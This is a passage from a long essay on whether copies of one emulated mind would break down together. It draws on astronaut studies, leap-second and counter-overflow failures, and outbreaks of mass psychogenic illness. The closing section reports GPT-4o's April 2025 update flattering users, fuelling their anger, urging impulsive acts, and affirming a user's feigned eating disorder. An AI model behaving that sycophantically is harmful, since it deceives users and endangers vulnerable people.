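Other long missions have had similar results. *Cognitive performance in ISS astronauts on 6-month low earth orbit missions* notes that several simulations found no decline in the average crew member's thinking, but that some people seemed more vulnerable, including those with depressive symptoms or high stress and lost sleep. Copies of one person would lack this variety. A million copies might all be fine if the original were one of the undisturbed Mars-500 men, but if he were *e*, they would all start with his tendency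 to become depressed.

His record doesn't show whether those copies would be depressed in the same weeks. He was at least mildly depressed in eight of the 74 weeks. If those weeks fell at random for each copy, about 108,000 of the million copies would be that depressed in any given week, and the employer could plan for it. If the stage of the mission determined them, all million copies would be depressed in the same eight weeks.

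The rise in his score during the second half suggests that timing played some part, but chance events late in the mission could also have caused it. To find out, researchers could run the same mission many times with copies started from one template, since a person would remember the earlier missions.

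## Computers that failed at the same moment: leap seconds and uptime counters

Thousands of computers often run the same program under much the same conditions, so they offer a rough comparison for a million copies of one man on the same simulated voyage, an experiment nobody can run. Some of these computers have failed together only because of the time. In 2012 and 2017 the trigger was a date, which every machine reached at once, however long it had been running. Other failures came after a fixed number of hours of running, which is more like copies of a mind reaching the same subjective age.

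### A minute with 61 seconds

Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the world's official time, comes from atomic clocks, which are steadier than Earth's rotation. Explaining Science's *The Quiet Demise of the Leap Second* (2026) puts the average solar day over the last 20 years at about 0.6 milliseconds longer than 24 hours. This adds up to a second every four or five years. Since 1972, timekeepers have kept UTC within 0.9 seconds of time measured by Earth's rotation by occasionally adding a second at the end of June or December. They have done this 27 times and have never had to remove a second, according to 许 (2026) in *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒*, a China Science Daily news report.

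Many computers can't represent a leap second. The timekeeping system that Linux uses gives every day exactly 86,400 seconds, so the usual solution is to set the clock back one second and count the last second of the day twice.

### 30 June 2012

Timekeepers added a leap second at the end of 30 June 2012. The next day the blog Some Bits (2012) listed Reddit, LinkedIn, Gawker Media and the Pirate Bay among the sites that had failed. 许 adds that an Australian airline's booking system went wrong and stranded passengers.

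The affected machines ran Linux, the operating system behind much of the web. John Stultz, a programmer at IBM, worked out the cause within a day or so and described it in *Potential fix for leapsecond caused futex issue* (2012). Linux has a system clock, which gives the date and time, and a set of high-resolution timers, which wake sleeping programs at precise moments. The timers keep their own record of the time. Whenever something changes the system clock, Linux is supposed to notify the timers so that their record matches it again.

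At midnight Linux set the system clock back by one second but did not notify the timers, so they stayed a second ahead. Suppose the system clock read 00:00:10 and the timers read 00:00:11. A program that had asked to wake at 00:00:20 would wake at 00:00:19, which would seldom matter. But a program that asked to sleep for half a second, until 00:00:10.5, would wake immediately, because the timers were already past that time.

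Many programs use short sleeps like this, lasting a fraction of a second, between checks for new work. Once the sleeps stopped working, these programs checked continuously and used all the processor time they could get. Stultz's *Fix leapsecond triggered hrtimer/futex load spike issue* (2012) lists the database MySQL, the browser Firefox and programs written in Java among them.

Stultz confirmed the diagnosis with a short test program. It set a computer's clock to ten seconds before midnight, scheduled a leap second, and slept for half a second at a time, printing the time after each sleep. When the leap second arrived, each sleep ended instantly and the program printed lines in rapid succession. After he restored the notification, the problem disappeared. The programming blog Winning Race Conditions (2012) explains that developers had removed the notification from Linux while fixing an earlier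 bug.

Some Bits reported that restarting an affected program did not help. The fault was in the operating system, so the restarted program used the same faulty timers. Setting the computer's clock to the time it already showed fixed the problem, because this sent the missing notification, which corrected the timers.

Restoring copies from last night's save would not help either if the fault were in the emulator. Someone would have to fix the emulator itself, which might take a single command if they knew where to look.

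The same leap second also made some machines freeze completely, which Stultz traced to a separate bug described in *Fix for leapsecond deadlock & hrtimer/futex issue* (2012). An investigator who sorted the failures by symptom might have thought the frozen machines and the overloaded ones were unrelated. The leap second's effect also depended on what each machine was doing, even when the code was identical. Many other Linux machines were unaffected, some presumably because they weren't running any program that slept in short loops.

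### Midnight on 1 January 2017

Cloudflare, which helps deliver a large share of the world's websites, runs software that looks up the numerical address behind a website's name. The software passes some lookups to other servers, times their replies, and favours the quickest. Graham-Cumming's *How and why the leap second affected Cloudflare DNS* describes what happened when a leap second occurred at midnight UTC on New Year's Day.

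If a lookup began a hundredth of a second before the clock went back and ended a hundredth of a second after, it took 0.02 seconds, but the clock readings gave a duration of minus 0.98 seconds. The software combined such measurements into a running average, which sometimes became negative too. The code that chose a server could not handle a negative number, so the lookup failed. Graham-Cumming, Cloudflare's head of engineering, blames the belief that "time cannot go backwards".

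The Register's *How the NYE leap second tripped up Cloudflare* (2017) suggests that the repair changed a single character. Engineers had it in place by 06:45 UTC, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Leap Second Causes Brief Hiccup for CloudFlare DNS* (2017). At its peak, the fault affected about 0.2% of lookups. The leap second reached the machines in all 102 data centres at the same moment, but only a small number failed. A machine failed only if it was timing a lookup when the leap second occurred and the result was still negative after averaging.

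Similarly, a sudden event could harm only the copies that happened to be tired and working on a particular kind of problem. Most of a million copies might not notice it, but if even 0.2% broke down, there would be 2,000 breakdowns at once.

Clock corrections would also look much bigger to a fast mind. At 1,000 times human speed, one outside second lasts almost 17 subjective minutes. If a virtual office's wall clock showed the outside time multiplied by 1,000, a leap second would make it jump back almost 17 minutes. Most people would assume the clock was broken, but a copy that already suspected its office was a test might take the jump as proof.

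### Softening the step, then abolishing it

Large technology companies learned to avoid the sudden step by "smearing" the extra second over several hours, as Guinness describes in *The leap second's time will be up in 2035*. If a company spreads it over a day, each second on its clocks is about 12 millionths of a second too long, and the clocks never go backwards.

An employer could apply this idea to bad news. If a firm has to extend the terms of a million copies, it could tell them in small groups over several subjective weeks. The total distress might be the same, or worse if rumours spread faster than the announcement, but at any point some copies would not yet have heard and others would have started to recover.

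Governments have decided to stop adding leap seconds. *Resolution 4* of the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) records their 2022 agreement to allow a larger gap between UTC and the Earth's rotation in or before 2035. Then the Earth's rotation sped up slightly, so timekeepers might have to remove a second for the first time. 许 reports an expert estimate that the chance of this would reach 30% by 2035. BIPM's *Session I of the 115th meeting*, the minutes of a March 2026 meeting, describes this possibility as a significant risk to critical infrastructure and the reason for bringing the change forward.

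On 15 October 2026, the member states voted to let the gap grow to one hour from 20 May 2027. That should take at least centuries, so the leap second of 31 December 2016 was probably the last.

Engineers have dealt with an added second 27 times, but never with a removed one. The timekeepers worried about removing one because programs that cope with a repeated second may contain a different mistake that only a missing second would reveal. After a million clean tests of one saved mind, Shulman's operator would know just as little about how it would respond to an event that had never happened.

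### Drives that died at 32,768 hours

A trigger tied to a date affects every running copy, however recently it started, so staggered starts offer no protection. Copies reach a trigger based on age at the same time only if they started together, so copies started a week apart reach it a week apart.

The clearest example is a fault in certain solid-state drives. In November 2019, the server company Hewlett Packard Enterprise warned that the drives would fail after 32,768 hours of operation, or about three years and nine months, unless their owners updated the firmware, the software built into the drive (HPE, 2019). Neither a failed drive nor its data could be recovered.

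The number 32,768 suggests the cause. Computers store whole numbers in a fixed number of binary digits. Sixteen digits, with one used for the plus or minus sign, can hold numbers up to 32,767, which is one less than 2 to the power 15. In many systems, adding one to 32,767 gives −32,768 instead of 32,768. If the firmware counted hours this way, the drive's recorded age would have become a large negative number at the end of its 32,768th hour.

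Drives with this fault failed without a gradual decline that their owners could notice. StorageReview's *HPE Announces Critical Firmware Update for Specific SAS SSDs* relays HPE's warning that drives put into service at the same time were likely to fail simultaneously. People who install a new server usually switch on all its drives on the same day. Servers often spread their data over a group of drives so that one or two can fail without any loss, but The FPS Review quotes HPE's warning that these groups would also lose data if more drives failed than the arrangement allowed for.

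HPE announced a similar fault in March 2020, at 40,000 hours, which ITPro's *HPE warns of 'critical' bug that destroys SSDs after 40,000 hours* converts to 4 years, 206 days and 16 hours. A later notice, which BugZero reproduces, warned that data on some drives might become inaccessible at 70,000 hours. HPE described the faults as unrelated. Neither 40,000 nor 70,000 is a power of two, so the explanation for 32,768 doesn't obviously fit them, but a fault can also arise when a programmer writes the wrong round number into a program.

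ServeTheHome pointed out that even a server with two different drive models could lose all its drives at once if both models had the 40,000-hour fault and the drives had started running at the same time.

### Four generators on one aircraft

In 2015, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to guard against the same kind of fault in the Boeing 787. Each of the aircraft's main generators has its own control unit, with a counter that overflows after 248 days of continuous power. The unit then switches to a failsafe mode and stops supplying electricity. The order warned that this could happen to the units simultaneously and lead to loss of control of the aircraft (FAA, 2015).

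A reader can guess the counter's size without the order stating it. A signed 32-bit number overflows at 2 to the power 31, or 2,147,483,648. If the counter goes up a hundred times a second, it reaches that number after about 21,474,836 seconds, or 248 days, 13 hours and 14 minutes.

Four separate control units are normally a good defence because all four are very unlikely to fail by chance during one flight. But the FAA warned that if a mechanic had switched them all on at the same time, all four would go into failsafe mode together "regardless of flight phase" (quoted in IndustryWeek's *FAA Warns Boeing 787 Bug Could Shut Off Aircraft Power*). Boeing had found the problem in laboratory testing, according to HeraldNet's *FAA says software problem with Boeing 787s could be catastrophic*.

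The FAA first required airlines to turn the power off and on again before 248 days had passed. Its *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) later required new software. Restarting the four units on different days would also have helped, because their counters would have overflowed on different days.

HPE's drives add up their hours of operation over their whole life, so turning them off and on would not have prevented the failure. A control unit on the 787 counts only from the last time it got power. An emulator could contain either kind of counter. If the count starts from zero whenever the emulator restarts, regular restarts will prevent the failure. If the count is part of the copy's saved state, a copy restored from last night's save will run for one more day and then fail again. Only a copy restored from a much older save, or from the template, will run for longer.

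### The backup that was the same age

Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, went down for about eight hours on 8 July 2022. The site ran on one server, with a second on standby, and each server kept its data on two identical drives so that either drive could fail without harm. LowEndBox's *An Incredibly Amazing Co-Incidence Of Doubled, Double Disk Failures!* reports that both drives in the main server failed, and that both drives in the standby failed a few hours later. The operators restored the site from backups.

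If each drive had a 2% risk of failing in a year, independently of the others, all four would fail on the same day by chance about once in 300 trillion years.

The site's moderator, who posts as dang, rejected wear as an explanation. The main server handled nearly all the traffic and wrote far more data, so its drives should have worn out much sooner than the standby's. But someone had set up both servers at the same time, perhaps with drives from the same batch. If the drives had the 40,000-hour fault, they would have reached the limit within hours of one another, regardless of how much data each had written. The hosting company estimated that the drives had run for between 39,984 and 40,032 hours.

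Nobody seems to have proved this by examining the dead drives. Alternatively, the standby may have failed under the extra load when it took over, but that would be surprising because its two drives had done very little for years. The equal-age theory explains all four failures. The Stack treats the outage as a probable case of the known fault and notes that a firmware fix had been available since 2020.

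A firm that kept a reserve of emulated workers could end up in the same position. If it started the reserve at the same time as the main workforce and let it run, the reserve would always be the same age as the workers it was meant to replace, even if it had rested the whole time. A reserve would not age while it was paused.

### What kept the failures together

The Hacker News drives probably failed within hours of one another because their hour counts were exact. If their clocks had run up to 1% fast or slow, drives that started together would have reached 40,000 hours over about 33 days, and the owner could have replaced many of them in time. The drives also ran the same code, so they all failed at the same count. Each drive worked normally through its last hour and then stopped completely, so its owner had no reason to replace it beforehand. If the drives had slowed gradually over several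 months, different owners would have replaced them at different times.

Brains keep time, but apparently without a running count that could overflow. The body clock that governs sleep runs on a cycle of roughly a day, which daylight keeps correcting. It tells the brain the time of day but not how many days have passed. Longer changes, such as puberty or memory decline in old age, build up over years and come at different ages in different people. Schizophrenia also begins at widely varying ages, and even identical twins often fall ill years apart.

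Copies would start with far fewer differences than twins, so they might stay closer together. A slow process can also be regular if it consists of many small steps. Suppose a harmful change in the brain is complete after 10,000 small events, separated by random intervals with the same average length. The randomness mostly cancels out, so the total time typically varies by only 1%. If the process takes 20 subjective years on average, most copies would complete it within about 73 subjective days of that average. At 1,000 times human speed, that is less than two hours of outside time either way. With only 16 events, as in Kramer and Hong's model of schizophrenia, the variation would be at least 25%, or five subjective years.

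This calculation's assumptions favor simultaneous breakdown. It assumes that every copy accumulates the events at the same average rate, but a copy with a harder job might accumulate them faster. It also assumes that nothing happens until the last event, but a living brain would more likely deteriorate gradually, as Nora Genain's did over three years. Somebody watching the copies could notice the early signs and change their conditions, whereas a drive at 32,767 hours would show its owner no sign of the coming failure.

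A mind can, however, keep exact time by checking a clock. Crews who know when their mission ends may lose heart at a particular stage of it. If all the copies were promised freedom on day 400 and the promise was broken, they would all find out that day. Their reactions would still depend on their mood and on what else was happening to them, so some might be angry while others despaired.

### Counters beneath the mind

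Even if the brain has no exact counters, the emulator needs them, because it calculates the brain's activity in small steps of simulated time and must keep track of which step it has reached. If each step represents a tenth of a millisecond and the program counts steps in a signed 32-bit integer, the count overflows after 214,748 subjective seconds, or about two and a half days. A copy running at 1,000 times human speed would reach that point in 3 minutes and 35 seconds.

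Any test lasting a few days would expose that mistake. A careful builder could avoid the problem by using 64 digits, which would last for about 29 million subjective years. Faults that take longer to appear are more dangerous, because a firm might copy the mind a million times first. A counter that went up a hundred times a second, as the 787's seems to, would overflow after eight months of subjective time, or six hours of real time at 1,000 times human speed.

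Rounding can cause a sudden failure without any overflow. Suppose the program stores the simulated time in seconds, in a common format that keeps about seven significant digits, and adds 0.0001 at every step. When the time reaches 2,048 seconds, the gap between adjacent numbers in that format is more than twice the step, so the computer rounds each sum back down to 2,048 and the simulated clock stops. Every copy's clock would stop at the same reading, about 34 minutes after the start, although the rest of the simulation might carry on.

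Many of these failures would crash the copies, which would not be a psychological breakdown, but some might leave the minds running in a disturbed state. The strength of a living synapse depends partly on how recently it was last active, so an emulator might subtract one time from another to find out how long it had rested. If the count had just become negative, the emulator would get a negative rest time, much as Cloudflare's software got a lookup time of minus 0.98 seconds, and could give billions of synapses the wrong strength in a single step. From outside, the result might look like a seizure or sudden confusion. The fault would also affect copies of unrelated people, as would the other emulator defects that Linssen and Koene worry about.

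Very short lives would not always protect copies. A copy that runs for an hour never reaches an age of eight months, but its machine may have been on for years. If the faulty counter belongs to the machine, all copies running when it overflows will fail together, including those that started a minute earlier.

Engineers can test for such faults before they occur. Stultz could set the clock to ten seconds before midnight instead of waiting for the next real leap second. The builder of an emulator could set each counter close to its limit, run one copy for a few minutes and see what happened. Subjective age can't be set forward in this way, so to learn how a mind copes with its two-hundredth year, somebody would have to let it live through the first 199.

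## Outbreaks of illness without a physical cause: a Tennessee school and tics spread by video

One person's symptoms can bring on similar symptoms in others who see them or hear about them, whereas a drive that fails at 32,768 hours does not affect the drive beside it. When symptoms spread through a group this way and no physical cause explains them, doctors call it mass psychogenic illness. An older name is mass hysteria.

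The symptoms are real. Wessely (2000), in *Responding to Mass Psychogenic Illness*, objects to the phrase "all in the mind" because ordinary bodily processes produce the symptoms and people suffer from them. A frightened person who breathes too fast loses carbon dioxide from the blood and becomes dizzy, even if there was nothing to fear.

*Protean nature of mass sociogenic illness* (Bartholomew and Wessely, 2002) describes two forms. The anxious form begins suddenly, when a group comes to believe in a threat that isn't there, and typically lasts a day. The motor form involves shaking, twitching or trances. It builds slowly among people stuck in an intolerable place, and usually lasts for weeks or months. The two can overlap. *Predictors of mass psychogenic illness in a junior secondary school* (Siamisang, Phologolo and colleagues, 2022) reports that in March 2019, students at a school in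 Botswana developed headaches together with abnormal leg movements, and a hospital admitted 133 of them within days.

Before 1900, most recorded outbreaks took the motor form. Nuns in strict European convents had fits that priests mistook for possession, and at one French convent they meowed together for several hours a day. In 1787, 24 workers at a Lancashire cotton mill had convulsions and felt they were suffocating, until a man named St Clare ended the outbreak by declaring it "merely nervous". At a girls' school in Basel in 1893, pupils shook too badly to finish their written work, recovered after school, and relapsed when they returned to the grounds. During the 20th century the anxious form became more common, and people blamed gas or bad food instead of demons. In each period the symptoms matched something the group already feared, and copies of one person would all start with the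 same fears.

### A smell in a classroom

On Thursday 12 November 1998, a teacher at Warren County High School in McMinnville, Tennessee, noticed a smell like gasoline about 15 minutes after she arrived. She soon had a headache, nausea, dizziness and shortness of breath, and several students in her room developed similar symptoms. More students felt ill as they left the room. Then the fire alarm sounded and everyone went outside. Many students watched as emergency crews from three counties arrived and ambulances took the teacher and several students away. That day 100 people went to the local emergency room: 80 students, 19 staff and a relative who had come to collect a child. The hospital kept 38 overnight and sent them all home in the morning.

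*Mass Psychogenic Illness Attributed to Toxic Exposure at a High School* (Jones, Craig and colleagues, 2000) reports that the fire department, the gas company and state safety officials found nothing wrong, so the school reopened on Monday. On Tuesday several students became ill enough to need ambulances. The school closed again, and another 71 people went to the emergency room.

Staff from 12 government agencies then looked for a poison. They surveyed the area from the air, explored nearby caves, drilled into the ground and took more than 220 air samples. Laboratories tested blood from 98 people and urine from 100. The only chemical of note was a trace of pesticide inside a wall, left over from construction. The pattern of illness did not suggest a gas either. People had fallen ill in 36 classrooms served by several separate ventilation systems, and they used more than 30 words to describe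 the smell. Four people became ill at home, and two while visiting students in hospital.

A month later, the investigators gave a questionnaire to the students in the teacher's classroom and in 15 others chosen at random. Of the 284 who answered, 71 had been ill. These are the rates for different groups of students:

| Group | Students | Share who fell ill |
|---|---|---|
| Saw another ill person | 106 | 40% |
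| Did not see one | 178 | 16% |
| Knew that a classmate was ill | 103 | 46% |
| Did not know of one | 181 | 13% |
| Noticed an unusual smell | 90 | 49% |
| Did not notice one | 194 | 14% |
| Girls | 166 | 33% |
| Boys | 118 | 14% |

Students who saw somebody ill were therefore about two and a half times as likely to fall ill themselves. Part of this difference may arise because students who fell ill and went to hospital would have seen other patients there. Students who had been ill may also have remembered the smell, and each other's symptoms, better than students who stayed well.

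Seeing someone ill explains at most about a third of the cases. If every student had fallen ill at the 16% rate of those who saw nobody ill, there would have been about 46 cases instead of 71. The other students who fell ill may have become afraid after hearing a rumour, or reacted directly to the smell and the alarm.

The alarm was a shared stressor because it alerted the whole school within minutes. During the evacuation, many more healthy people saw the sick than would have in one classroom, so the symptoms could spread more widely. The second wave came after the same people had returned to the building, amid heavy news coverage that Jones and colleagues think may have contributed to it. For an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, the five days between the two waves would take about seven minutes of real time.

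Three-quarters of the students in the survey had no symptoms, and the investigators initially recorded only 172 ill students and staff, or 9% of the school. Some students presumably told nobody they felt ill until they answered the questionnaire. Even among students who saw another person ill, 60% stayed well.

The school nevertheless lost 18,000 person-days to the closures, about nine for each student and staff member. The closures kept far more people from their work than the illness did. An operator who paused a million copies after a few hundred fell ill might similarly lose most of the day's output.

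### Deciding that there was no poison

Jones and colleagues concede that it is very difficult, and perhaps impossible, to prove that no poison escaped detection. The first smell may well have been real, because several of the traps meant to keep gas from entering the teacher's classroom through the floor drains had dried out. A harmless smell from a drain could have started the outbreak without itself making 100 people ill.

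Doctors disagree about how much the failure to find a physical cause proves. If they diagnose psychogenic illness by excluding everything else, the diagnosis is only as reliable as the search, and victims of an unfamiliar poison could be misdiagnosed. Jones (2000), first author of the Tennessee study, argues in *Mass Psychogenic Illness*, a guide for doctors, that they can also look for positive signs, such as symptoms that spread between people who can see one another and fade once they leave. Jones found few confirmed poisonings in which patients had almost no abnormal test results and investigators could not quickly identify the cause. That is reassuring, but an outbreak whose poison was never found would not be counted among confirmed poisonings.

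Doctors also should not assume that an unexplained smell is harmless. The Health Protection Agency's *Mass psychogenic illness and how to respond* (2009) reports an early result from a random sample of chemical incidents in the United Kingdom, in which 13 of 280 (4.6%) appeared to be psychogenic.

It is easier to check whether fits have a physical cause. MDedge's *Mass psychogenic illness risk factors and treatment* describes ten girls at a school in North Carolina who had attacks resembling epilepsy or fainting. Doctors filmed four of them while recording their brain activity and found that their seizures were not epileptic. The girls' symptoms mostly disappeared after a two-week holiday. By then, more than half of the ten had received epilepsy drugs.

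Emulated minds would allow a more direct test. If one copy of our accountant broke down after watching another break down, an operator could rerun it from an earlier save, keep it from seeing the other copy's breakdown, and check whether it still broke down.

### Tics from a video channel

In February 2019, a 23-year-old German named Jan Zimmermann launched a YouTube channel about living with Tourette syndrome, a condition that causes repeated, involuntary movements and sounds called tics. The channel, Gewitter im Kopf ("thunderstorm in the brain"), gained a million subscribers in less than three months. Four months after the launch, a specialist clinic in Hannover began to see patients with symptoms very similar to his, according to Psychiatric Times' *Tourette's or mass sociogenic illness*.

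Tourette syndrome usually begins in childhood, often with simple tics of the face. Most of these patients were teenagers or young adults who had abruptly started making complicated movements and saying whole phrases. Neurologists call such symptoms functional tic-like behaviours because they look like tics but come from a change in how the brain is working, not from Tourette syndrome or an injury. A patient can have both conditions.

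In *Stop that! It's not Tourette's* (2021), Müller-Vahl, Pisarenko and colleagues argued that this was the first outbreak of mass psychogenic illness to spread only through social media. They called Zimmermann its "virtual" index case, meaning that the others had caught it from him without meeting him.

The best evidence is how closely the patients' symptoms matched Zimmermann's. Fremer, Szejko and colleagues interviewed 32 of the clinic's patients for *Mass social media-induced illness presenting with Tourette-like behavior* (2022). Zimmermann calls his condition Gisela, and 17 of the patients had also given theirs an old-fashioned German name, such as Günter or Hildegard. Seven shouted "Pommes" (French fries), one of his phrases. Many used the same swear words as he did, though this is weaker evidence because plenty of Germans who have never seen the channel use them too. Seventeen changed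 the pitch of their voice when they spoke the phrases, as he did.

The researchers selected patients who had watched the channel, so that all 32 had seen it is weak evidence that it caused their tics. The names and phrases they shared are harder to explain without the videos. Stress might explain why a teenager developed tics, but not why patients shared phrases such as "French fries".

Social media played some part in an earlier outbreak, in 2011 and 2012, when 19 young people, nearly all adolescents, developed tics at a school in Le Roy, New York. *The Rise of Functional Tic-Like Behaviors*, a narrative review, notes that some of them uploaded videos of their symptoms. But those affected also shared a school, whereas many of Zimmermann's viewers presumably never met him or one another, so symptoms can spread without physical presence.

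The tics usually began suddenly in each patient, but not in all patients at the same time. The cases in Fremer and colleagues' sample began over a period of up to two and a half years, presumably in part because people found the videos at different times. Copies running at 1,000 times human speed would experience two and a half years in 22 hours, so a human manager might see one outbreak where the copies saw a long series of separate cases. If an employer showed every copy the same video at the same moment, the video would also act as a shared stressor, and the cases could begin much closer together.

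Few people in the wider population became ill. *A systematic review to characterize functional tic-like behaviors* (Gary, Shaw and McGuire, 2026) summarises a household survey of 9,253 people in Germany, in which between 0.17% and 0.36% had probably had tics of this kind. The survey relied on people's own reports, so these figures are uncertain.

### Videos, lockdown or earlier anxiety

Many clinicians first noticed the increase in functional tics during the COVID-19 pandemic, when teenagers were isolated and anxious. At clinics in Boston, new cases of functional tics rose from two before the pandemic to 17 afterwards, while cases of ordinary developmental tics went from 114 to 112. At a children's hospital in Sydney, functional tics rose from 2% of tic cases in 2018 to 36% in 2021, yet only 18% of those patients had a record of watching tic videos. Gary and colleagues' review covers both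 studies.

The pandemic can't have started the German outbreak, because 19 of Fremer and colleagues' 32 patients had developed their tics before COVID-19 reached Germany. But it may have helped the tics spread, since it left people with more worries, more screen time and less company.

Prior mental illness was common. In an international registry of 294 patients, also in Gary and colleagues' review, 66% had an anxiety disorder and 80% had at least one psychiatric condition. Clinics see the people who are struggling most, though, which may raise these rates. *What distinguishes patients with mass social media-induced illness presenting with Tourette-like behavior* compared the Hannover clinic's 32 patients with 1,032 people who had Tourette syndrome or other chronic tics. The two groups had similar rates of anxiety and depression, so anxiety does not explain why a patient developed one kind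 of tic and not the other.

Videos don't account for every case either. About 57% of the patients in the registry had watched tic content before they became ill. In Minnesota in 2021, public health investigators studied eight girls at one high school and concluded that the tics had probably spread through direct contact. Berg and colleagues compared patients in Calgary with healthy people and people with Tourette syndrome, and found no significant difference in exposure to tic videos or in suggestibility. The study included only 35 patients, but it suggests that many people watch such videos and stay well.

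These findings fit together if the videos mostly determine the form of the symptoms, while stress and earlier troubles help determine who gets them. The German patients may have been vulnerable without being especially prone to tics, since the same unhappy teenager might have developed fainting fits in a school where others fainted.

Most patients improve, but not always quickly. In *Long‐Term Follow‐Up of Patients with Mass Social Media‐Induced Illness*, Hartung, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 of the 53 patients the Hannover clinic had assessed, an average of 26 months after their initial assessment. Seven had recovered completely, 19 had improved, four were unchanged and none was worse. The 23 who did not take part may have fared differently.

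Other results are less encouraging. Gary and colleagues' review includes a London study of 43 adolescents, in which about two-thirds improved or recovered but around a fifth got worse. In a Calgary group of 83, symptoms eased on average over a year, but 19% to 25% of patients worsened in each six-month period.

Hartung and colleagues expected patients who spent less time on social media to recover better, but found no significant difference. They suggest that the videos trigger the tics without keeping them going. They did not ask what the patients were watching, so someone who spent less time online could still have watched the same channel. If Hartung and colleagues are right, removing a harmful message would protect the copies that hadn't seen it but do little for those that had.

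### How symptoms might spread

Expectation is the best-supported explanation for the anxious form. People who believe they have breathed poison become frightened, the fear produces symptoms, and the symptoms seem to confirm that they were poisoned. When Iraq first fired missiles at Israel during the Gulf War, people feared that the missiles carried chemical weapons. None did, but about 40% of civilians near the attack reported trouble breathing, according to Bartholomew and Wessely. They also describe a 1985 outbreak at a Singapore school that began amid a rumour of gas from a building site. Investigators concluded that "those who accepted the idea succumbed", though people who already felt ill would have had more reason to accept it.

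Paying attention to the body probably contributes to these outbreaks. Most people can find a slight headache or a tight chest if they look for one. In Tennessee, 41 of the 186 people in the initial group reported a fever, but medical records showed a temperature above 37.7°C in only one of them. This suggests that many people misread ordinary sensations, although it doesn't show that paying attention made them ill.

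The evidence from tics is better, because symptoms change when attention moves elsewhere. Distraction reduced symptoms in 31 of Fremer and colleagues' 32 patients, and 25 went hours at a time without any, often while concentrating, relaxing or playing sport. Clinicians at a London hospital advised schools to pay less attention to tics, and six of their ten patients improved. There was no comparison group, so some of the six might have improved anyway. All of this evidence concerns what keeps symptoms going, which may differ from what starts them.

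Imitation would explain why symptoms resemble those of a particular person. At a London school in 1907, a girl with a paralysed left arm broke her right arm. Within days of her return to class, three other children had lost the use of their left arms and a fourth had severe pain in hers. Bartholomew and Wessely consider such symptoms unconscious, so a child who copies a paralysed arm need not be pretending.

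It is less certain that people are more likely to imitate somebody like themselves. As evidence, Fremer and colleagues point to the sex of the presenters. Half of their patients were male, while about nine in ten patients were female in English-speaking countries, where one of the most popular presenters of tic videos was a young woman. But boys may have watched Zimmermann more, in which case likeness affected who saw the videos and not how strongly the videos affected them. The Hannover patients also included three women aged 30 or over, who had little in common with Zimmermann, a man of 23.

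Friendship may matter as well as likeness. In Tennessee, knowing an ill classmate was associated with a larger increase in risk than seeing an ill person, but the margins of error overlap. Among recruits at a Californian army barracks in 1988, those who saw others fall ill, or saw medics "resuscitate" them, were three times as likely to report symptoms. The recruits were alike in age, sex and occupation, but the study did not compare similar witnesses with dissimilar ones, so it can't show how much their likeness mattered.

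### When the sufferer is a copy

A copy that watches another copy collapse sees someone with its own voice, habits and memories. If likeness aids imitation, copies would probably be especially likely to imitate each other. Imitation may not require a human body or human fears, since AI agents already pick up behaviour from their own copies.

A doctor can truthfully tell a student who sees a classmate fall ill and fears being next that there was no gas and that the student is healthy. But a copy with the same fear would be partly right, because another copy's breakdown is real evidence of a weakness they may share. Empty reassurance would probably fail with a copy that knew this, and it could do harm. Wessely warns that people who are not believed may stay ill, partly to prove that they were ill at all.

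The similarity between copies could make honest reassurance more effective, though. Jones advises doctors to tell patients that others with the same symptoms are getting better. A copy could hear this from hundreds of recovered copies, and would have more reason than any student to expect to recover as they did.

Contagion also requires some kind of contact, so a million copies in sealed offices could not catch anything from one another, however similar they were. If the copies do need to talk, an operator could separate them by cutting every connection with one command. This might be enough to stop an outbreak of the anxious form, which usually ends soon after people leave the scene and one another. But at 1,000 times human speed, an hour of spreading panic takes 3.6 seconds, so a program or a supervisor running as fast as the copies would have to give the command.

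Cutting connections would not remove messages that copies had already sent or stored. If a frightened copy left a note in a shared file, copies started from the template the next morning would read it. The operator would have to find and remove the note and separate the copies that had already read it.

Restoring the copies to states saved before the outbreak would erase their memory of the alarm, which doctors in Tennessee could not do for the students. But any smell, rumour or news coverage that had caused or spread the alarm would remain.

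The Tennessee survey can't be used to predict how many copies would fall ill. Like the national rates of mental illness, the 40% rate among students who saw an ill person could mean that some students were more prone to the illness, or it could be due to chance. If a million copies of one student all saw the same thing, most might fall ill or most might stay well under the first explanation, while about 40% might fall ill under the second.

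The motor form would be harder to stop, since it usually arises from the conditions in which people live. In the Malaysian state of Kedah, 36 girls at a strict religious boarding school had fits of screaming and apparent possession over five years, despite repeated visits from healers. In 1987 some of them took hostages at knifepoint and demanded changes. The outbreak ended after a former prime minister met them and oversaw their move to a more liberal school. *A case report of mass conversion disorder* describes a more recent outbreak in rural Nepal, where 25 schoolgirls recovered within three months after counselling and changes at their school. An employer who separated its copies but sent each one back to the same intolerable job would probably see the symptoms return.

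## One language model, many instances: GPT-4o in April 2025 and later tests

The running instances of one language model are far more alike than the minds of the people in those outbreaks, and they are the closest existing thing to copies of a mind.

Most of a model's behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers set during training that stay fixed while people use the model. A company loads the same weights onto many servers and runs many conversations at once. The weights and, usually, a shared system prompt (written instructions that the company places before the user's first message) serve as a template for each conversation, or instance. The instances soon produce different text because users write different things and the model picks its words with some randomness.

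An instance operates much more simply than an emulated worker would. Its conversation never changes the weights, so it can draw only on the text it is given and any notes the service has kept about the user. It most resembles the workers in Hanson's forecast who start from a saved state, do one task and stop. Unlike an emulation, it is not a model of anybody's brain. Language models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal of despair, so despairing text from a model is not evidence that it suffers. But instances can show whether systems with the same starting state go wrong in the same way, and whether they do so at the same time.

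### The update of 24 April 2025

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode. OpenAI began replacing the model with an updated version on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's longer account from 2 May, adds that the update endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

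ChatGPT behaved the same way in unconnected conversations. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder, asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and got them.

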